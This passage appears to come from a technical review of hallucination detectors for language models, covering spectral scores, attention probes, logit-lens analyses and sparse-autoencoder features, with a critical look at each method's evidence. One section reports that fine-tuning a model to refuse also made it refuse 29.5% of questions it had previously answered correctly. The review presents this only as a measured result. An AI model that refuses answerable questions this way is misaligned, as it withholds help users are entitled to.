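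Within a single subject the hidden score can do much better, reaching 0.92 on multiplication, but only 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting. Mixing the subjects hurts because the typical score differs more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by changing the number in each answer by up to 5 in either direction and measuring how far the original's score stood out from those of the altered copies. On small errors across all three subjects, this raised the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96 and the attention score from 0.55 to 0.89. The correction requires a number to alter and six more passes through the model. It also compares the number with its neighbours, which is easier than judging an answer in isolation.

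### Counting directions, and comparing answer with prompt

In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) replace the average of logarithms with a count. The D-Score is the number of singular values (the square roots of the dot-product matrix's eigenvalues) that are at least 1/τ of the largest, where τ is a tolerance set in advance. If the vectors in the earlier example were tokens of two texts, the singular values would be 1.73 and 0.14 for the first text and 1.41 and 1 for the second. With τ = 5, the D-Scores would be 1 and 2. Very small eigenvalues strongly affect the hidden score but don't affect this count, and rescaling all the hidden states doesn't change the count either.

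They hypothesize that a model processing a false claim represents both the claim and some evidence against it. They prove that if this evidence adds q directions, each strong enough to count and at right angles to those already in use, the D-Score rises by at least q. The proof is sound, but it assumes that false claims add such directions, which is what most needs to be shown.

The D-Score beat the hidden score on all three models tested. On FAVA, a set of model responses with annotated factual errors, its AUROC was 62.9 to 67.0, compared with 57.1 to 58.4 for the hidden score. On RAGTruth summaries it was 57.3 to 61.5, compared with 51.9 to 55.0. These modest figures come from the best layer for each model, so results would probably be a little worse if the layer were chosen in advance.

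Raimondi and colleagues also tested their hypothesis's prediction that the score should work better on errors the model can recognise. They asked each model whether a response was hallucinated and kept only the hallucinations it caught, along with all the sound responses. The AUROC rose from 67.0 to 72.5 on Llama-3-8B and from 63.9 to 65.5 on Vicuna-7B, but barely changed on Llama-2-7B (62.9 against 62.8). They also warn that long or varied texts may raise the score without any error, since a text with more tokens can have more directions.

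HIDE, the method of Chatterjee and colleagues, also needs only one answer, but it compares the answer with the prompt and uses no eigenvalues. A keyword extractor selects up to 20 tokens from each, and HIDE takes their hidden states from the middle layer. It calculates how similar the prompt's tokens are to one another and does the same for the answer's tokens. It then measures how well the two patterns of similarity match, using a version of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which is 0 when two variables are statistically independent. A low score means that the answer depends little on the prompt, and HIDE flags it.

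On Llama-3-8B, HIDE scored 76.9 on SQuAD and 79.0 on Natural Questions, while EigenScore with five samples scored 66.6 and 64.4. On TriviaQA, HIDE scored 65.7 and EigenScore scored 81.1. Short answers are a likely reason for HIDE's lower score there, because it gives every one-token answer a score of 0, whether the answer is right or wrong.

The measure has two further problems. It needs paired observations, but HIDE selects the prompt and answer tokens separately, so it pairs tokens only by their positions in two keyword lists. HIDE also changes the standard formula so that it works with fewer than four tokens, and the change makes the score depend on the number of tokens. If all the prompt tokens are equally similar to one another, and so are all the answer tokens, the standard formula gives 0, but HIDE's gives (n − 1)/n² times the product of the two similarities, where n is the number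 of tokens. This multiplier is 0.25 for two tokens and about 0.05 for twenty.

*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) describes a third approach, EigenTrack, which follows the spectrum as the model writes. It repeatedly computes several statistics of the eigenvalues, including their entropy, the gaps between them and their distance from the pattern that random noise would produce. A small recurrent network processes these values in order and learns to recognise the sequences that accompany hallucinations. EigenTrack is therefore a trained detector, unlike the other scores here.

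### Mechanism or disagreement

It is debatable whether any of these scores reveals how a model produces an error. On one view, EigenScore simply measures disagreement between answers and uses hidden states as a convenient way to compare them. Its founding hypothesis concerns what a model says when asked repeatedly, not the computation behind an answer. Identical answers get almost identical scores whether they are true or false. SelfCheckGPT, which compares answers using a separate language model, also works nearly as well, coming within 2 to 6 points of EigenScore in Chen and colleagues' own tests.

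The other view is that the spread reflects something in the computation itself, such as competing candidate answers. A score computed from a single answer can't measure disagreement between answers. Chen and colleagues found that hidden states from layers near the middle of the model work much better than those from the first or last layers. In their examples, clipping extreme values also made the model's answers more varied, which suggests that those values contribute to its consistency.

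For EigenScore, the first view is more convincing. Middle layers may simply represent the meaning of an answer better than other layers, which would help any comparison of answers. Clipping is a separate intervention, and EigenScore only measures its effect on the answers. A mechanism is more plausible for the single-answer scores, and there is at least a specific proposal for the D-Score. But an AUROC of about 60 could easily come from length, topic or relevance, given how strongly the hidden score reacts to them. Raimondi and colleagues leave tests that separate texts by length to future work. A more direct test would be to find the extra directions, remove them while the model processes a false claim, and check whether it becomes less likely to recognise the error.

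## Failures in recalling a fact about a subject

Unlike work on EigenScore and related methods, some studies start from an account of how a model looks up a fact and examine where that process goes wrong. This account covers facts made of a subject, a relation and an object. In "The capital of Chad is N'Djamena", the subject is Chad, the relation is "capital of" and the object is N'Djamena.

### How a model completes "The capital of Chad is"

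Most of the account comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues and by Geva and colleagues on answers that models got right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, summarise it in three steps, which for this example would be:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks enrich the hidden state at "Chad" with attributes of the country. These might include Africa, Arabic, French and N'Djamena.
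2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry this information to the last token, "is", where the model predicts the next word.
3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute that the prompt asks for, and "N'Djamena" becomes the most probable continuation.

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Geva and colleagues could trace only 30% of facts to a single attention head.

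The account allows for at least two kinds of factual hallucination. A model that learned very little about Chad adds few attributes in its early layers, so the heads have little to carry forward. A model that learned a lot about Chad may carry plenty of information forward and then pick the wrong item, such as Moundou, the country's second-largest city. The first error should be visible because less information flows from the subject, but it is much less clear that the second would be.

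### SAT Probe

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) builds a detector around the second step. It treats a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in" has one constraint, the player's name. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two.

Their detector, SAT Probe (short for constraint satisfaction probe), uses the attention weights from the last token before the answer to the tokens that name the constraint. For each head it keeps only the highest of these weights. Earlier work suggested that the subject's last token matters most, but for "Kelly Oubre Jr." the model attends mainly to "Oubre" and barely to "Jr.". A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the answer satisfies the constraint:

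P = σ(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + b)

A₁ is the highest attention weight from the first head, A₂ from the second, and so on for every head in the model. The weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples, and σ turns the sum into a probability. With two constraints, the detector multiplies their probabilities. If it gives 0.9 for the Hemingway constraint and 0.5 for the dates, the probability that the whole answer is right is 0.45.

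Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested SAT Probe on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2 with ten datasets and more than 40,000 prompts. Seven datasets have one constraint per question and three have two. The main baseline is the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. Another is the subject's popularity, measured by the number of site links on its Wikidata page. The table gives AUROC for the questions with one constraint.

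| Question | 7B: confidence | 7B: SAT Probe | 7B: popularity | 7B: confidence and attention | 70B: confidence | 70B: SAT Probe | 70B: popularity | 70B: confidence and attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
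| Song's performer | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.89 | 0.98 | – | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| Person's citizenship | 0.51 | 0.71 | – | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.78 | – | 0.70 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 0.77 | 0.75 | – | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | 0.77 |

Across all three models, confidence beats SAT Probe in 14 of the 21 comparisons and ties in one. SAT Probe's six wins are all on mother tongue and citizenship. Confidence also needs no labelled examples, whereas SAT Probe needs a training set for each type of question. SAT Probe does a little better on questions with two constraints, where it beats confidence in six of nine comparisons, although the scores are lower (0.63 to 0.84). It can also estimate which of the two constraints the answer fails, which a single confidence value can't do.

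Combining confidence and attention usually gave the best result, so the attention weights contain some information that the output probability doesn't. The gain is small for most questions, though.

The detector also works before the model has finished computing. With attention weights from only the first half of the layers, it lost little or no accuracy on most datasets for the 7B and 13B models, and slightly more for the 70B model. Stopping the model at that point would save about half the running time on questions it would have answered incorrectly. These results fit the recall account, in which information leaves the subject in the middle layers, before the model arrives at an answer.

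SAT Probe may simply be detecting obscure subjects. Models answer better about famous players, and a regression on attention weights alone predicted a player's popularity with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 on held-out players in all three models. SAT Probe beats popularity as a detector wherever both are available, but by only 0.01 on football teams with the 70B model.

An attention weight doesn't reveal what a head passes on, as the museum example showed, but this matters less than one might expect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried the size of the vector that each head adds from the constraint tokens, and the results barely changed. Size doesn't reveal content either, though, and heads could move a lot of information about Chad that still favors the wrong city. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes attend to the constraint and still fail. Their method also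 requires the constraint tokens to be marked in advance, which is easy with templates and harder with ordinary questions.

### Early and late failures

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to find the step at which recall fails. They gave fill-in-the-blank queries to Llama-2-7B-chat, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which answered 50%, 25% and 27% of them correctly.

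For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the output of every feed-forward block at the subject's last token. If the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that enrichment had worked but the attention heads had later failed to select the answer, and they called the error an extraction hallucination. If it never reached the top 1%, they called the error an enrichment hallucination.

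By this test, 78% of Llama-2's errors and 70% of Pythia's were extraction failures, but only 33% of GPT-J's were. When Llama-2 made an error, it seems to have usually retrieved the right answer but failed to output it.

That conclusion depends on a generous threshold. The correct answer passes if it ranks among the top 320 of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens in any one of 32 layers. A token ranked at random in each layer would pass about 28% of the time. Neighbouring layers give similar rankings, which lowers this figure, but a plausible wrong answer could pass as easily as the right one. For example, a city's name may rank highly after almost any country. The correct answer was therefore probably available to the model in fewer than 78% of the errors.

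Yu and colleagues also ran a patching experiment. They added random noise to the subject's tokens and kept the cases in which the noise shifted the model towards the correct answer. They then copied individual feed-forward and attention outputs between the original and noisy runs to find which accounted for the shift. The largest effects came from early feed-forward blocks at the subject for enrichment errors, and from late attention at the last token for extraction errors. These results support the split between the two kinds of error, though Jiang and colleagues caution that noise in experiments of this kind may make a model behave artificially.

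Yu and colleagues also found that subjects were more strongly associated with both the wrong and the right answer in extraction errors than in enrichment errors. They measured association as the dot product of the subject's and answer's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In extraction errors, it averaged 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one, compared with 0.81 and 0.47 in enrichment errors. Extraction errors were also easier to reverse with noise, which failed to make the model prefer the right answer 45% of the time, compared with 86% for enrichment errors. Yu and colleagues say that the models were less certain when they made enrichment errors, but their table shows higher average entropy, and so less certainty, for extraction errors (4.76, compared with 4.54 for enrichment errors).

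The paper doesn't offer a detector, and its main measurements couldn't serve as one. Checking whether the correct answer ranks in the top 1%, or whether late attention favours it over the alternatives, requires knowing that answer, but a detector has only the answer the model gave.

Yu and colleagues used their findings to reduce errors. They fine-tuned each model to raise the correct answer's probability in the early feed-forward outputs and its lead over the wrong answer in the late attention outputs. On reworded Natural Questions that Llama-2 had got wrong, this raised accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also reduced accuracy less on questions that the model already answered correctly. Because they trained both steps at once, it's unclear which one helped.

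### Errors about facts the model knows

Jiang and colleagues studied errors on facts that a model can sometimes recall. They wrote up to four prompts for each fact and kept the facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right with one prompt and wrong with another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

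Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the correct answer through the layers at the last token. At its best layer before the output, the correct answer ranked first 78% of the time with prompts that worked and 31% of the time with prompts that failed, averaged over relations. Most failures therefore seem to happen because the correct answer never becomes the top prediction. In some others, it does but then drops in rank, which they attribute mainly to late feed-forward blocks that lower its score and raise the wrong answer's. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the late failures to attention heads.

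When the model answered correctly, the probability of its answer tended to jump around layer 20 of 32. Wrong answers showed no such jump, but traces of them appeared from the early layers, before the model had finished processing the question. These traces were visible with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. Jiang and colleagues interpret these answers as guesses.

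Their detector uses this difference. It records the probability of the answer's first token at each layer, under one lens or both, and gives the resulting curve to a support vector machine, a standard classifier. With both lenses, accuracy was 88% on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, 87% on OPT-6.7B and 82% on Pythia-6.9B. Unlike Yu's measurements, this method doesn't require the correct answer.

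There are reasons to be cautious about the 88% accuracy. The curve ends at the output layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own confidence in the token, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how well a detector using only that confidence does. They also don't say how many of the test answers were correct, so it's hard to know how accurate a detector that always gave the same answer would be.

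The third reason is that many of the errors weren't false claims. In a hand-labelled sample of about 200, a little over half named the wrong thing, about a fifth expressed uncertainty, like the one about Barrow, and the rest were irrelevant. A classifier may easily distinguish "not" from "mathematics", so the result on wrong names alone would be more informative.

The three kinds of error were about equally common for obscure and famous subjects. If the model can recall a fact with one prompt but not another, it has learned that fact, so the subject's obscurity should matter less than it does in SAT Probe's data.

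### When wrong answers follow the same process

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it recalls his strong links to the city. For a subject it knows nothing about, such as Brenda Johnston, it may just name a city.

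Researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata. They then blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if this change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

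The associated errors looked like correct answers at every step of the recall account. The subject's hidden states were about as large as in correct answers, and the attention heads moved about as much information from the subject to the last token. The final hidden states also overlapped with those of correct answers. Unassociated errors had smaller subject hidden states and weaker attention, and their final hidden states resembled one another.

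Cheang and colleagues count an error as associated only if the model relies heavily on attention to the subject, so strong attention in these errors follows from the definition, as they acknowledge. The evidence from the subject's hidden states and the final hidden states is more independent of the labels, because they didn't use either to sort the errors.

They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

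| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer's token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The detector in the first row, which uses the same kind of input as SAT Probe, finds unassociated errors very well but does little better than guessing on associated ones. Every detector in the table does poorly on associated errors. The plain probe on the last token does best, at only 0.69. Mistral showed the same pattern, with attention scoring 0.58 on associated errors and 0.87 on unassociated ones.

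A recall-based detector will probably miss errors in which the model retrieves real information about a familiar subject but takes the wrong answer from it. For example, the model might name Moundou, a city in Chad, as the country's capital. Sparse-autoencoder features that mark an entity as known would probably miss this error too, because Chad would be a known entity whichever city the model named.

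Associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA's errors in this data, but the threshold is strict, and the share depends on how widely viewed the subjects are. Among the least-viewed people on Wikipedia, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most-viewed, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. People probably ask more often about famous subjects, and they are more likely to trust a confident answer about one.

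This result is in some tension with that of Jiang and colleagues, whose detector did well on facts that the model knew. Both results could hold if most of Jiang's errors came from prompts that failed to trigger recall at all. Their finding that the correct answer usually never surfaced supports this explanation, as do the non-answers in their sample. On associated errors, the probability of the wrong answer might instead jump in the middle layers, as it does for a correct answer. Running the curve-based detector on Cheang's two groups would test this.

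Cheang and colleagues also found that the overlap limits how well a model can be trained to refuse questions. After fine-tuning on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Fine-tuning on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to associated errors to only 33%.

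### Absent and inaccessible memory

A model may fail to answer because the fact was never in its training data (absent memory) or because it learned the fact too weakly to retrieve it (inaccessible memory). An absent fact has to come from an outside source, but some change to the prompt or the model's internals might recover an inaccessible one.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a behavioural test that separates errors by whether rewording the question fixes them. Kim and colleagues ask each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and five ways of choosing tokens, but without hints. They call the original error a semantic illusion if any attempt gives the right answer, and a confabulation if every attempt is wrong and none expresses uncertainty. They don't count the remaining errors, in which the model says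 at least once that it is unsure, as hallucinations. Under this scheme, Jiang's errors on known facts would all be semantic illusions, including the responses that expressed uncertainty, because the model gave the right answer to another prompt.

When Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered trivia and short factual questions, 62% of their errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. An instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. The share of semantic illusions barely changed.

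They then ran 14 published detection and mitigation methods. The seven that detect errors through uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected roughly 20% of confabulations, well below what one would expect if that knowledge always contained the missing fact.

Detection differed less between the two error types. The uncertainty-based methods missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. With the "I don't know" instruction, they missed 50% of confabulations, but few errors still counted as confabulations and results varied widely across methods. Detectors that use internal signals caught confabulations more often than semantic illusions, though there were only four of them. This agrees with Cheang's results if confabulations tend to involve subjects the model knows little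 about.

The test has a weakness as a measure of knowledge, because it counts a fact as accessible after one correct answer. For semantic illusions, the median share of correct answers over 30 paraphrases was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses, especially where there are few plausible answers. More attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from all 30.

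The test also does not show whether a confabulation occurs because the model lacks the fact or because it cannot retrieve a fact it has stored, since the model fails every attempt in both cases. Yu's logit-lens check could in principle help, because a correct answer that ranks highly inside the model but never appears in the output would suggest that the fact is stored. The check would need a much stricter threshold than the top 1%.

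Some confabulations may involve facts the model has stored. NoVo and ActLCD, two methods that act on a model's internals without giving it extra documents, corrected a few confabulations. But NoVo chooses from a list of candidate answers, and Kim and colleagues point out that a list containing the right answer can itself supply the missing fact.

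## Sparse-autoencoder features

Most of the errors that Cheang and colleagues could easily detect concerned people the model knew little about. If a model's hidden states show whether a name is familiar, a detector could use that signal before the model answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

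To build a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a language model on ordinary text, record its hidden states at one layer and train the autoencoder to rebuild each state from a few active features. This training doesn't change the language model.

For a hidden state x, the first half of the network, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature:

a = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the state from the activations:

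x̂ = a · W_dec + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are vectors of learned constants. JumpReLU sets an activation to 0 if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each row of W_dec is a direction with as many entries as the hidden state. A feature is one of these directions, together with the encoder weights that determine how much of it a given state contains.

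Training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. Some autoencoders penalise the sum of the activations instead of the number that are nonzero.

Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring the constants, the network can rebuild the state exactly with activations of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with an activation of 5 on the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the two features and 0.1 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. A direction that recurs in many texts therefore tends to get its own feature. Researchers can often name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, but the loss doesn't measure meaning,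 so the name is a guess that needs checking.

Researchers can also raise a feature while the model runs, by adding its decoder direction d to the hidden state:

new x = x + α · d

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. The labels are imperfect because a model can get a fact right by chance.

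They then ran public autoencoders on the hidden state at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score is the share of known entities on which it fires minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for features that mark unknown entities. For example, a feature that fires on 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. They scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four types. They left out features that fire on more than 2% of tokens in random text. The best features came from the middle layers, around layer 9 in the 2B model.

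Each of the two features chosen in Gemma 2 2B responds to different kinds of names. One fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the other on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the features of all three models on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

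| Share of the new songs on which the feature fires | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features responded in the expected direction, but in both Gemma models the unknown-entity feature did not activate on nearly half of the new songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data, perhaps because older songs share them.

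The features might also just mark how predictable a token is, since the end of a famous film title is easy to guess. Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features and the probability of the token (at most 0.067), and concluded that predictability can't explain them. This check is weaker than it looks, because the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on only 0.6% of tokens. Even if those tokens were one standard deviation more predictable than average, a feature that was either on or off would have a correlation of only about 0.08 with predictability.

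### Steering refusals

The steering experiments used the chat versions of the models, which sometimes decline to answer a question, responding that they lack the information. Ferrando and colleagues asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by matching the answers against a list of typical refusal phrases. They steered strongly, adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

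Raising the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B produced refusals almost 100% of the time for all four types of entity. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Altering the model's weights so that no component could write along the feature's direction sharply reduced refusals. The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Raising the known-entity feature did much less. It reduced refusals slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama initially refused most of these questions, which left plenty of room for a reduction. The paper's claim that this feature makes models invent answers rests largely on one printed example. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented details when the feature was raised. There is much better evidence that the unknown-entity feature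 causes refusals than that the known-entity feature causes hallucinations.

The strength of the steering also matters. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it has no information about. At strengths of 200 and 300, its output stated that it lacked the information. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, the output described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it was a garbled instruction.

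The features also affect attention. In Gemma 2 2B, the heads that carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt attend more to known names. Raising the known-entity feature increased attention to the name significantly more than all ten random features did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of ten did in Llama. Raising the unknown-entity feature lowered attention more than nine of ten random features did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten did in Llama, but more than only one of ten did in Gemma 2 9B. This may partly explain SAT Probe's results, since low attention to a subject could result from an earlier failure to recognise it.

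None of this detects wrong answers, so Ferrando and colleagues searched for a feature whose activation just before the model starts to answer differs between right and wrong answers. They left out questions the model refused. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it activates on phrases about undisclosed or undecided matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. An AUROC of 0.73 is fairly impressive for one feature measured before the answer exists, but they don't compare it with a plain probe or the model's own confidence.

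### Refusal as the default in Claude

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a related account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model whose internals the company could study. The paper's features come from a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the feed-forward blocks' outputs instead of reconstructing a hidden state.

According to this account, Claude declines to answer by default because "can't answer" features are active when a user asks a question. Features for known entities suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answers because the known-entity features suppress the refusal. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, Claude declines because nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers activated the known-entity features during the question about Batkin, Claude claimed that he plays chess.

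This suggests that a hallucination might begin when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model knows almost nothing else about the person. Anthropic's example is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. When asked to name one of his papers, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write.

Anthropic's account only partly fits Ferrando's results. In both, recognising a name works against refusing, but in Ferrando's experiments the known-entity feature had a weak effect in Gemma and none on refusals in Llama. The models, features and steering strengths all differ, so each result could be right for its own model. Anthropic's evidence comes from a few prompts, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude.

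### RAGLens

Features for unfamiliar names are of little use when the answer should come from a supplied passage. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, a detector of contextual hallucinations. RAGLens selects features using labelled answers, with no prior hypothesis about which ones matter. In this respect it is closer to a plain probe than to the attention-based detectors.

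RAGLens runs the passage, question and answer through a model and passes the hidden state of each answer token through an autoencoder. The autoencoder for Llama-2-7B has 131,072 features, of which 192 are active at a time.

It then applies max pooling, which reduces each feature to its highest activation on any token in the answer. If a feature has activations of 0, 0, 6 and 0 on four tokens, the result is 6, while the average would be 1.5. In a 400-token answer with one such activation, the maximum would still be 6 but the average would be 0.015, so max pooling can preserve the signal from a single invented date in a long answer.

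Next, RAGLens measures how much each pooled feature z reveals about the label y (hallucinated or not), using mutual information:

I = Σ p(z, y) · log₂ [ p(z, y) / (p(z) · p(y)) ]

The sum runs over both labels and 50 ranges of z. Suppose half the answers are hallucinated, and a feature fires in 80% of those and in 20% of the faithful ones. Its mutual information with the label is 0.28 bits, where 0 would mean the feature is no help in predicting the label and 1 would mean it predicts the label perfectly. RAGLens keeps the 1,000 features with the highest mutual information.

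Finally, it fits a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z₁₀₀₀)

P is the probability of a hallucination. For example, if β is −1 and the only nonzero contributions are 1.5 from one feature's curve and −0.3 from another's, the total is 0.2 and P is 0.55. Logistic regression has the same form, but every curve must be a straight line. The additive model can learn, for instance, that a feature matters only above a certain activation, and a reader can still see what each feature contributed.

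### RAGLens against other detectors

The table gives AUROC as a percentage on two sets of human-labeled answers. The P(True) score comes from asking the model whether its answer is true.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B, Dolly | Llama-2-13B, RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 60.5 | 67.9 | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| P(True) | 70.9 | 61.9 | 85.0 | 64.2 |
| SAPLMA | 71.1 | 65.0 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
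| ReDeEP | 74.6 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| RAGLens | 84.1 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 85.7 |

RAGLens beats the best of 20 baselines by 8 to 10 points on the smaller model, and by 5 and 1.5 points on the larger one. Some of the baselines may be weaker than they should be, because Xiong and colleagues seem to have copied several results from the ReDeEP paper, including its doubtful entropy and perplexity scores.

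Each step of the method seems to help. With Llama-2-7B, the full detector scored 81.9 on RAGTruth summaries, 88.4 on question answering and 84.5 on turning data into text. Replacing the additive model with logistic regression lowered these scores to 76.6, 84.7 and 80.1. Keeping the additive model but using only the last token's features gave 75.1, 81.0 and 83.0. The autoencoder's own contribution is less clear, because raw hidden states processed the same way did about as well when the detector kept many dimensions.

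Xiong and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for max pooling. They show that if a feature fires rarely, but slightly more often per token in hallucinated answers than in faithful ones, the pooled value becomes more informative as answers get longer. The proof assumes that each token activates the feature independently and that hallucinated and faithful answers have the same length.

The second assumption matters because max pooling is sensitive to length. A feature that fires at random on one token in a thousand will be active somewhere in about 10% of 100-token answers and 33% of 400-token answers. If long answers contain more hallucinations, this useless feature will look predictive. None of the baselines uses length alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the score comes from length.

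The argument also assumes that most activations are zero. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, however, detection was more accurate with the values computed before the threshold, most of which are not zero, than with the sparse activations. Accuracy was 78.1% against 76.1% on RAGTruth, and 68.7% against 56.4% on meeting summaries. So some of the useful information lies in values that the autoencoder normally discards.

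Xiong and colleagues also used RAGLens to help Llama-2-7B correct itself. They showed the model its answer, told it that the answer contained hallucinations, and sometimes also pointed out the suspect words. Human annotators found hallucinations in 32 of 45 original answers, 28 after the general warning and 25 after the specific one. The improvement was smaller when GPT-4o judged 450 answers: the hallucination rate fell from 37.8% to 36.4% after the general warning and 34.2% after the specific one.

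### HalluSAE

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, apply autoencoder features to factual hallucinations in Gemma-2-9B. They picture a hallucination as a sudden shift in the model's internal state, like a change of phase in physics. The "energy" of a state at a given layer is the squared distance between its feature activations and the average activations for correct answers:

E = |a − μ|²

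The difference in energy between hallucinated and correct answers stayed near zero up to layer 22, then grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35. HalluSAE uses only those 13 layers.

The comparison with a phase change is doubtful because hidden states tend to have larger norms in later layers, and the squared distance between them grows with the square of the norm. If hidden states became 4.5 times larger with no other change, the energy gap would grow about twentyfold.

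HalluSAE then scores each feature by how much it favours the wrong answer's token over the right one's:

C = a · d · (u_wrong − u_right)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is its decoder direction, and the vectors u are the ones the model's last step uses to score the two tokens. If a is 5 and the dot products of d with the two vectors are 0.4 and −0.1, then C is 2.5, because the feature adds 2 to the wrong token's score and subtracts 0.5 from the right token's score. A logistic regression uses the 100 features with the strongest scores, out of 131,072 per layer. The right answer is needed only to choose the features, so the finished detector can run without it.

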